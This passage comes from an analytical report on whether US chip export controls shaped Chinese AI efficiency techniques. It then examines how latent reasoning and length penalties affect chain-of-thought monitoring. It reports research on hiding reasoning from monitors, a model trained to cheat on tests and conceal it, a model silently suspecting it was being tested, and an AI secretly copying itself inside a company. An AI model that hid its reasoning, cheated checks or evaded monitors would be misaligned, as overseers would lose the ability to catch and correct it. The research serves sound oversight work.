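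Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese research as a whole in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted their emphasis, relative to American researchers, toward compressing models, running them efficiently, fine-tuning only a few of their parameters, and using them on small devices. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers also made more copies of language-model code projects to work on, an increase of 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The gap was widest around the export controls.

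This fits the argument from Brookings and the Internet Governance Project that scarcity has driven Chinese efficiency work. But ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rule, and the two countries may have responded differently to ChatGPT. Chinese companies were behind and had less money, and their government was promoting open-source software. Jin and colleagues treat the result as an association.

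### Signs of other motives

DeepSeek says it designed V4 as it did because attention takes more and more compute as texts get very long, which holds back agents and reasoning models. It attributes V4.1-Flash's design to the cost of serving agents that read a great deal. DeepSeek doesn't give export controls as the reason for the architecture in either report, but that doesn't rule them out, because a Chinese company has political and commercial reasons not to advertise its chip shortage. Still, DeepSeek's explanation is plausible without the controls, since American developers' agents read just as much, and Google has offered a model with a million-token context since early 2024.

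DeepSeek also hopes that processing long texts with less compute will let its models reason for longer. When written tokens take less compute, developers have less incentive to have models reason without writing it out, although DeepSeek separately penalizes length when it trains the model's reasoning modes.

The timing is also evidence against the controls being the reason for latent attention. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in May 2024, when Chinese companies could legally buy H20s with plenty of memory and no rule yet restricted HBM. Latent attention saves memory, which the rules restricted least at the time. A general chip shortage may still have been part of the reason, because a company with too few chips has less memory in total. Similarly, DeepSeek's researchers published a version of sparse attention in February 2025, two months before the H20 restriction.

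Many of the ideas came from developers with no chip limits:

- Google researchers built large mixture-of-experts models years before DeepSeek.
- Meta researchers proposed the form of multi-token prediction that inspired V3's. A small extra module guesses the token after next, and the main model checks the guess. V3's guesses are right 80% to 90% of the time, which makes its output 1.8 times as fast.
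- Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training.
- Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and Nvidia.
- V4.1-Flash's division between reading and writing layers builds on YOCO, a design from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University.

By a rough count from Barnett's catalogue, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. Even that share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work.

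Where a method came from doesn't show who would have used it. Nvidia offered 8-bit training to everyone, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no large open model trained that way before V3. Getting it to work took months of engineering, and a company short of chips had more to gain from that work than one that could order more.

Efficiency has also improved quickly across the whole field. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. K3 came out about a year after K2, so Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain is roughly what an ordinary year would bring even without a chip shortage.

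Zhao and colleagues also compare DeepSeek with Mistral, a French start-up that the controls didn't restrict, and present efficient design as a way for small teams to compete with companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips. A lack of money would also give small teams a reason to design efficiently. That explanation is weaker for DeepSeek, because its founder said in 2024 that the company lacked chips, not funds.

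### Does the shortage also slow invention?

If researchers need many chips to invent new techniques, a shortage could reduce the number they invent while increasing demand for efficient ones. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips for current work.

Some innovations took little compute to develop. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24, or 80,000 times as many. Nine of the 36 innovations in the catalogue needed almost no computation, because they produce the same mathematical result as an older method and researchers only had to check that they ran faster. DualPipe is this kind of innovation. Such work may still need a large cluster for a short time. ZeRO,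 a method for dividing the data structures used in training a model among many chips, took negligible computation but needed hardware with the capacity of about 50 H100s.

Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek tested each technique extensively on small models, tuned as little as possible at large scale, and then put everything into one full training run. The larger of the 8-bit trials trained a model with about 21 billion active parameters on roughly a trillion tokens. That comes to 1.3 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of V3's pretraining compute. A richer laboratory could have run more trials at full size and might have found things that DeepSeek missed.

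The conclusion may not hold for much longer. Among the innovations in Barnett's data that needed significant compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware capacity by 2.1. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 operations on about 1,000 H100s. The November 2026 rule allows a Chinese company to rent roughly 750 H100s from a data centre without a licence. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, those chips would take 39 days to complete one such project, and most projects fail. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s of its own would take three days.

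Because the catalogue covers only pretraining, it can't show how much compute researchers need to improve reinforcement learning.

### How much did Chinese developers learn from American models?

Distillation is an alternative explanation for how Chinese models became so good for so little money. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The student model gets worked solutions that would otherwise take a lot of trial and error, and therefore compute, to discover.

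In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Moonshot. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.001% of V4-Pro's pretraining text. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it could matter substantially in post-training, where developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. DeepSeek has said it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models.

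Distillation may explain part of V3's skill, and so why a given benchmark score seems to cost so little, but it can't explain the efficiency of the engineering. V3 would need 70 kilobytes of cache per token, and 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens of pretraining, whoever had written its training data. A model's reported cost can also leave out the cost of its teacher. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly with data from its own R1 series, but it reports only 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, and the $5.6 million doesn't include the cost of developing R1.

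The controls probably make distillation more attractive, because it replaces a developer's scarce compute with another company's. But distillation would also appeal to a company that lacked only money or time. A model trained on another model's responses from a chat service can copy only the text in those responses, so it can't learn a way of reasoning in vectors from them.

### A judgement on each technique

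"Hastened" in this table means that developers would probably have adopted the technique without the controls, but later or less thoroughly.

| Technique | Were the controls the reason? | Main ground for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 without tensor parallelism | Probably caused | American rules made NVLink slow, and DeepSeek cites this |
| Versions of V4 for Huawei chips | Probably caused | Nvidia's best chips were unavailable |
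| Four-server limit and DualPipe | Hastened | H100 clusters have the same slow network between servers |
| 8-bit training | Hastened | Nvidia already supported it, but scarce chips raised the payoff |
| 4-bit weights and cache | Hastened | Memory was scarce, but American developers use 4 bits too |
| Latent attention | Likely without them | It came before the limits on memory |
| Compressed sparse attention | Likely without them | Every developer of agents has to pay for long texts |
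| Separate reading and writing layers | Likely without them | The idea came from Microsoft and Tsinghua |
| Linear attention in K3 | Likely without them | It builds on American work and also improves quality |
| Mixture of experts, multi-token prediction | Likely without them | Google and Meta developed them first |

Beijing has its own reasons to want Chinese models to run on Chinese chips. Even without the export controls, it might eventually have pushed developers toward Huawei's chips, though probably not by 2026.

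The judgements on memory are the least certain. OpenAI released open models with 4-bit weights in August 2025, before Moonshot did, which suggests that the technique would have arrived without the controls. But V4 and V4.1-Flash appeared after Washington had restricted HBM and the H20, and DeepSeek names HBM capacity as one of the main obstacles to lower costs. The limits on memory may have led DeepSeek to shrink its cache further and sooner than it otherwise would have. A comparison with American models' cache sizes could test this, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them for their leading models.

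## Does reasoning in hidden states defeat oversight?

The techniques described in DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's reports leave the chain of thought in text. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of that text with vectors, or adds a hidden channel beside it. How much this harms oversight depends on how much a model can work out between readable steps and whether researchers can recover the hidden reasoning.

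### Four ways to reason without words

Coconut, Meta's method from 2024, changes little in an ordinary transformer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, explain how it answers a question:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the hidden reasoning.
2. Its top layer produces a vector. An ordinary model would use this vector to pick a word, but Coconut passes the vector itself to the bottom layer as the next input.
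3. The model repeats this for a fixed number of steps, six in their experiments.
4. A closing marker switches the model back to writing, and it gives the answer.

Training starts from written solutions and replaces the written steps with vectors, one step at a time, until none are left. CODI, a later variant, trains one model to solve each problem both in words and in vectors, and to reach the same internal state just before the answer either way.

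Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems:

| Type of reasoning | Accuracy | Tokens and hidden steps, including the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 4 |
| Written | 59.4% | 30 |
| Coconut | 35.7% | 10 |
| CODI | 56.0% | 13 |

CODI was 3.4 points less accurate and needed less than half as many steps. But the written solutions in this test were bare equations, so there was little text to cut. Leading models write thousands of tokens on a hard question, and this experiment doesn't show that a few hundred vectors could replace those tokens.

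A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes each token. Running 60 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 120 different layers once, but the chip has to store only half as many layers. Looping therefore saves memory, but it saves arithmetic only if the extra work per token lets the model write fewer tokens or use fewer layers. Researchers have trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters whose answers improve when it runs more loops.

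Abstract chain of thought adds new tokens to the model's vocabulary that don't correspond to words. The model learns to reason in strings of these tokens, and Redwood Research explains that its training doesn't encourage any particular relationship between them and human language. Each new token takes a full forward pass, as an ordinary token does, so the method saves compute only if the model reasons in fewer tokens than it would with ordinary ones. An overseer still gets a log of the tokens, which Coconut doesn't leave, but has no dictionary for translating them.

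The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 keeps writing ordinary words and adds a hidden channel beside them. At each step, Wang and colleagues combine the word just written with the top layer's vector from the step before:

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the top layer's vector and e is the vector that represents the word. W_H and W_G are matrices that the model learns in training. The function σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The word thus controls how much of each part of the hidden vector passes through.

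The two matrix multiplications are the only extra work per token, so the method mainly adds compute during training. Training also has to keep the loop stable, because a small error in the vector can grow with each pass through the loop. When Wang and colleagues trained with one or two passes per batch of text, the loop became unstable once it ran for more passes than in training. Giving 3% of the batches a third pass fixed this, and the loop then stayed stable for 1,000 passes. They don't know exactly why three passes are enough, and some training schedules that used less compute failed.

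A full-bandwidth model produces what looks like a normal chain of thought, but the text may show only part of the reasoning. This makes the method harder for a monitor to notice than Coconut, which leaves an obvious gap where the text would be.

A developer may not need to pretrain a new model to get such a loop. Researchers have added one through the middle layers of an already trained model with 1.7 billion parameters, and brief fine-tuning was enough to improve its performance in mathematics.

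### How much can a model work out unseen?

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed comparing these designs by counting the operations that have to happen one after another, however many chips are available.

To add four numbers, for example, a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two results, so the sum takes two rounds. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Consider a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

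- Each unit in the lower hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 rounds.
- Each unit in the upper hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 round), adds them (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 3.

The depth of the whole network is 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a language model's entire computation this way, including all the forward passes that produce an answer, and mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't go through a marked point.

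Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. It also limits the circuit's size, because an enormous lookup table could otherwise reproduce any model. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds.

The measure is useful because some problems seem to need many consecutive steps. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve certain planning problems. Redwood Research argues that many of the most dangerous things an AI might do, such as secretly setting up unauthorised copies of itself inside a company, would take this kind of planning, with the model repeatedly revising its strategy. A model with little opaque depth would have to do some of that planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor could catch it.

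The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this partly open. Sheffield and colleagues, who developed Redwood's version, count a point as readable only if:

- pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, such as text or code
- the developer hasn't added other kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens
- the developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats the text as a code for something else.

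Coconut, abstract chain of thought and the hidden channel of the full-bandwidth transformer all fail this test. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood's version of the depth is roughly

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ s⌉ + 17)

- L is the number of layers.
- d is the hidden dimension, the length of the vector that passes from layer to layer.
- s is the sequence length, the number of tokens in the text.
- ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

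Most of the depth comes from large sums. Each layer sums over d numbers three times, over about 4d numbers once, and over the s tokens of the text once. The 17 consists of 2 extra rounds for the sum over 4d, 7 for a sum over the 128 numbers in a typical attention head, and 8 for smaller operations.

Google's Gemma3-1B has 26 layers, a hidden dimension of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976 rounds. Redwood's more careful count is 1,954: 73 for each of the 22 layers limited to the last 512 tokens, 79 for each of the four that cover the whole text, and 32 for choosing a token.

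Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model because they allow only very simple operations in each round, while Redwood allows any function of two 32-bit numbers. Depths are therefore comparable only if they are calculated under the same rules.

If a model reasons in text, its depth stays the same however much it writes, because every token is a readable point. If it reasons in vectors, each step adds the depth of another forward pass. These are the figures for a model as deep as Gemma3-1B:

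| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Any amount of written reasoning | 1,954 |
| All layers looped four times | About 7,800 |
| Six hidden steps | About 11,700 |
| 1,000 hidden steps | About 1.95 million |

According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has an opaque depth above 17,000, even though Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have unusually high depths for their number of layers. A model with only a billion parameters that took a thousand hidden steps would have about 115 times the opaque depth of the deepest of these open models.

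Looping is a much smaller change when there are few loops. Redwood estimates that the depth of ordinary transformers would double every three to four years if training compute kept growing at its historical rate. Looping the whole model twice gives the same doubling at once.

Wang and colleagues note that their hidden channel doesn't increase the total depth of computation used to write an answer, since an ordinary model with the same number of layers also runs them once for every token. This is compatible with Redwood's concern, because the longest chain of computation in an ordinary model goes through the written words, while the full-bandwidth transformer has an equally long chain that bypasses them.

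Opaque depth measures how much unseen reasoning a model's design allows, but the model may do very little of it. The measure also doesn't account for ordinary post-training, so it stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, or if a developer trains a model to do in one forward pass what it used to write out in several steps.

### Reading the hidden steps

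An overseer may be able to get some meaning from a vector. The last part of a language model turns vectors into probabilities for words, and researchers can apply it to a hidden step to see which words the vector most resembles. This technique is called the logit lens.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example from a Coconut model built on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. At successive hidden steps, the model's top candidates included 30 (the minutes spent on crosswords), 40 (the minutes spent on sudokus) and 70 (the total).

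They checked this systematically for four models by searching the top ten candidates at each step for a complete correct solution. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly. Solutions taken from other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the search wasn't simply finding patterns in noise.

For these figures, the search could use any number that appeared in the question. Without those numbers, the share fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held the result of each calculation but not the numbers that went into it. The logit lens also rarely showed whether the model was adding or multiplying. An overseer would see something like "30, 40, 70" and have to work out the rest of the calculation.

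That is manageable for school arithmetic but harder when nobody knows the right solution. To handle this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess what a hidden step may be calculating, edit the question and see whether the vector changes as expected. If the model is working out 10 × 3, changing three crosswords to four should change the 30 to 40. They tried three edits for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could verify a full line of reasoning for 93% of correct answers when at least one edit had to work at each step, and for 67% when all three had to.

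The method worked up to 62 percentage points less often on this model's wrong answers. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because overseers most need to understand a model when it makes mistakes.

The hidden steps were also unnecessary for some tasks. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the hidden reasoning. The models that reasoned in text still needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute most of the gain in scores on these puzzles to the training, whereas earlier work had credited hidden reasoning.

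### Readable numbers can mislead

Even if a vector contains a readable number, the model may not use it. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* with a control model. It went through the same course of training as Coconut, but with fixed filler tokens in place of the hidden steps, so it never fed a vector back to the bottom layer.

Researchers had reported that Coconut solves route-finding puzzles by tracking several routes at once and gradually narrowing them down, but the control showed the same pattern. In arithmetic, correct intermediate results appeared under the logit lens more often in the control than in CODI. These patterns therefore can't be evidence of a process that depends on feeding vectors back into the model.

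Aswal and colleagues then removed the hidden steps and measured accuracy again. All the models were versions of GPT-2:

| Model | Route-finding, with and without hidden steps | Arithmetic, with and without hidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% |
| Control with filler tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% |

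The standard Coconut and CODI models needed their hidden steps for arithmetic but not for route-finding. Removing the steps gives a model an input unlike those in its training, which could explain part of the drop in arithmetic performance. But Aswal and colleagues found more direct evidence when they copied the hidden steps from one arithmetic problem into a run on another. The output moved substantially towards the first problem's answer.

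An overseer who relied only on the logit lens could therefore watch a pattern that doesn't affect the model's decision and miss the calculation that does. Written reasoning has a similar weakness, since models sometimes give reasons in their chain of thought that aren't the real ones. With vectors, the overseer also has to worry about whether they have been translated into words correctly.

### Can a monitor catch misconduct without the text?

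*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* reports the most direct test. The researchers gave models questions with a hint, such as a statement that the user thinks the answer is 1020, and checked whether monitors could tell when the hint had changed the answer. They ran each question with and without the hint to find out whether it had, but showed the monitor only the run with the hint. All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Besides CODI, the test covered SIM-CoT, which trains a decoder to restate each hidden step in words.

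In arithmetic, the written reasoning often revealed that the hint had changed the model's answer. When it had, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise, so monitors that read the reasoning did well. The reasoning helped them little on common-sense questions, because a model can write a plausible case for almost any answer.

For most tasks and models, the best monitor was a probe of the model's internal activations. The researchers then tried the probes on new data sets. In this table, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

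| Type of reasoning | Arithmetic | Questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.53 |

In arithmetic, the hidden-reasoning models were nearly as easy to monitor as the others. On social questions, CODI came close to the model with written reasoning, but the probe for SIM-CoT was hardly better than guessing. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't help on common-sense questions either, because it produced the same phrase about "People" at every step.

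This makes it doubtful that hidden reasoning always defeats monitoring, but the test favours the probes because the researchers trained them on many labelled examples of the behaviour they had to find. A developer worried about sabotage has few real examples to train on and may not know what form it will take. Written reasoning is useful partly because a monitor can read it without such training. Qwen3-14B, an off-the-shelf model, scored 0.87 on the new arithmetic problems just by reading the chain of thought, matching the trained probe for CODI.

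The misconduct was also artificial, because the researchers had to train the models to follow hints. Before that training, the hidden-reasoning models made little use of hints in arithmetic, and CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when a user suggested the correct answer. The training also gave the models no incentive to conceal that they were following hints.

### Would larger models be harder to read?

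All three experiments used models with at most about a billion parameters, and the hidden-reasoning models took about six hidden steps. For a model as deep as Gemma3-1B, six steps give an opaque depth of about 11,700, which is less than the deepest open text-based models have in one forward pass. The experiments therefore give little evidence about the designs that worry safety researchers most, which could take thousands of hidden steps.

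There are some signs that hidden reasoning gets harder to read as models get larger. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B, the share of Coconut's correct answers with a verified line of reasoning fell by up to 49 percentage points. CODI's share changed by no more than 8 points, so the training method may matter as much as size. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

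The training in these experiments probably made the vectors easier to read. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so their hidden steps tend to be compressed versions of human ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn hidden reasoning in pretraining, without written solutions to copy. The full-bandwidth transformer learns to use its hidden channel in pretraining, but it still has to predict human text at every step, which may keep the channel closer to language. Nobody has published a test of this.

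Reinforcement learning could make oversight harder. If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, a model that can reason in hidden states can avoid the penalty by moving that reasoning out of the text. Redwood Research expects models that can do many steps of reasoning without writing them down to stop writing down such thoughts much more easily than models that have to use text. It also expects them to reason in less human ways, such as following several lines of thought at once.

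The problem could also extend to communication between models. Agents that work in teams now mostly exchange text, which people can read. Redwood points out that once a developer has models that reason in vectors, it may be very easy to let them send vectors to each other. A monitor would then be unable to read the messages between agents as well as their chains of thought.

### Translating internal states into text

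Tools for reading models' internals have improved a lot in 2026, and researchers have tried some of them on large models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic developed. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a vector of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains them together, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions, so a description has to carry a good deal of information about the vector to score well.

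Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that made the model misbehave.

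The training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true or even understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway. But Redwood Research warns that with enough text and training, the two models could reconstruct the vector almost perfectly from a private code that only looked like English. Redwood therefore doesn't count a model as readable just because such a tool translates its hidden steps into words and back.

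Other tools look for concepts in the middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one called the Jacobian lens and found that the new version more reliably shows the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. They present this as an early result. Aswal and colleagues mention a case in which the original lens suggested a strategy that causal tests didn't support, the same problem they found with the logit lens.

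These results come from models that reason in text. The closest test on a larger model with hidden reasoning is Google DeepMind's work on DiffusionGemma. The model drafts many words at once and refines them over several rounds, passing hidden vectors from each round to the next along with the draft. DeepMind's researchers argue that they can often work out what those vectors mean. Redwood Research welcomes the work but doubts that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and predicts that the methods will become less effective as models grow.

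In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had become more worried about relying on models' outputs and written reasoning, because reading them may catch fewer problems as more of a model's thinking goes unwritten. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a chain of thought. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

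Translation also takes compute, which a developer short of chips would be trying to save. Suppose 2,000 hidden steps replace 10,000 written tokens, and the tool describes each step in 100 tokens. The model that writes the descriptions is about as large as the one under study, so each forward pass takes about as much compute. Translating every step would take about 200,000 passes, 20 times as many as the written reasoning. Translating 80 of the steps would use up the 8,000 passes saved by reasoning in hidden states.

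To use less compute, a developer could check only a small sample of conversations or train a smaller translator. Probes take almost no compute, but each one detects only what its makers trained it to detect. If a chip shortage pushed a developer into hidden reasoning, the shortage would also give it a reason to translate as little of that reasoning as possible.

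## Do models trained to think in fewer words become harder to monitor?

A developer can save compute without changing the architecture by training the model to write less before it answers. During reinforcement learning, the developer deducts a little from the reward for every token of reasoning, so the model learns to reach its answers in fewer tokens. The shorter chain of thought is still in ordinary language, but it may leave out reasoning that a monitor needs.

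### How a length penalty works

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash this way to control the cost of serving users. An instruction at the start of the prompt gives the model an effort level, b, from 1 to 100. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the reward for each attempt then includes the term

r = −min{C_max, k(b) · ℓ/L_norm}, where k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

- ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L_norm is a reference length.
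- k(b) is the penalty rate at effort b, and k₀ is the rate at b_min, the lowest effort used in training.
- τ controls how slowly the penalty fades as effort rises.
- C_max is the largest possible deduction, so tokens beyond that point cost nothing.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model solves a problem twice, once in 4,000 tokens and once in 12,000. With invented constants (k₀ = 0.4, b_min = 25, τ = 25, L_norm = 10,000 and C_max = 0.5), the rewards are:

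| Effort | Penalty rate | Short solution | Long solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.840 | 0.520 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.941 | 0.823 | 0.118 |
| 75 | 0.054 | 0.978 | 0.935 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.016 |

Training compares each attempt only with others at the same effort level. It strongly favours the short solution at effort 25 but hardly distinguishes it from the longer one at effort 100.

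The model gets the most reward if it stops when another token would add less to its chance of success than to its penalty. DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of further thinking shrinks exponentially, so the best length rises linearly with b. If the chance of failure on a type of problem halves about every 2,080 tokens, the constants above give a best length of about 6,400 tokens at effort 25 and 15,400 at effort 100. The model would solve 88% of such problems at effort 25 and more than 99% at effort 100.

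In DeepSeek's tests on eight benchmarks, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long. Accuracy rose by only 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex, a much harder mathematics test. Even at effort 25, the model wrote an average of 4,600 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, which still gives a monitor plenty to read.

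The length penalty is the same for every token, regardless of content. In the example, a 40-token admission that the model is about to cheat on a test would lower the score by 0.0016 points at effort 25. That puts only tiny pressure on the model to drop the admission, but the penalty doesn't favor keeping it either. A line of algebra is penalized at the same rate, but the model may need it to get the answer right.

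Developers with plenty of chips also have reason to shorten their models' reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested several length-control methods on mathematics and coding and found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The use of a length penalty is therefore not evidence of a chip shortage, although a shortage would give a developer reason to set a higher penalty.

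### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

Models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found this across 13 evaluations, which tested for behaviors such as deception, bias and cheating on tasks. But a model trained to think briefly may behave differently from one that thinks briefly because a user chose a low setting.

A direct test comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a length penalty for 200 steps. On GPQA Diamond, its average chain of thought shrank from 71 sentences to 24. Another language model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether an unaided human could follow it). The combined score is the geometric mean of the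 two:

| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The largest drop is about 8%, which is small given that the text lost two-thirds of its sentences. But the test used ordinary exam questions, which gave the model no incentive to conceal its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which developed the two scales, cautions that they don't test whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

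Other experiments, like the hint tests on hidden-reasoning models, check whether a monitor can tell that a cue swayed the answer. They often use a score called g-mean², which is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used this score to test several small models trained with different methods for shortening their reasoning. When the cue was a profile of the user, no model's score fell by more than 0.08, even though some chains of thought were 70% shorter. The shortest ones still began by summarising the profile and relating the answer to the user's views.

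The results were worse on medical questions. The score for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length budget. If the monitor is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, its accuracy fell from 93% to 79%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified 40% of responses as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before the training.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up on the forum LessWrong, reports the opposite effect. Its experiments also used Qwen3-4B, along with two other small models, and applied the length penalty only to correct answers. The models then answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. As the penalty shortened their reasoning, models that switched to the hinted option more often relied on the hint openly in that reasoning. The penalised model was also more likely to admit using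 the hint when asked afterwards.

Earlier work found that length penalties make reasoning less faithful, but it measured faithfulness by searching for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". A model can mention a professor's suggested answer, write that it will think independently, and then choose that answer anyway. The keyword search counts this as faithful, but the newer, stricter test does not. When the researchers applied the stricter test to the earlier models, faithfulness rose with length penalties there too, and they don't know why. Shorter answers were already more faithful on average, but about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

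They did find that the penalty encouraged shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text, Qwen3-4B originally checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After training, its accuracy fell to 84%, and in half of its wrong answers it had only considered the text paragraph by paragraph.

The two results for Qwen3-4B don't necessarily conflict. The medical test used a tight length budget and counted the monitor's false alarms, while the LessWrong test included only answers that had switched. Moderate penalties probably do little harm to monitorability, but severe ones can do a lot. Length alone also doesn't predict the harm well. Olmo3-7B, another small model, wrote more under a tight budget than Qwen3-8B did under a different shortening method, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

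### Restoring what the penalty removed

Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with further training. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for a pair is high if the answer is much more probable after its own chain of thought than after the others:

reward = (1/|o|) · [log p(o | x, z) − log (average of p(o | x, z′) over all the chains)]

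Here x is the question, z is the chain of thought, o is the answer, |o| is the answer's length in tokens, and z′ stands for each chain in turn. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer is equally probable after all four chains, the reward is zero. A second term discourages the model from inventing a private code by penalizing changes in which answers follow from a given text.

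On GPQA questions, this training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME questions, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. A developer short of compute would therefore have to give up a fifth or more of the savings and run another round of training to recover only part of the lost monitorability.

Simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well in this case, but not when a model had learned to conceal something. Anwar and colleagues trained a small coding model that cheated on tests and hid it so well that a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Rewarding the model for writing about four times as much raised this to 3.9%. With their method, the reasoning was almost the same length as this longer reasoning, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating that remained.

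### Reasoning that never reaches the page

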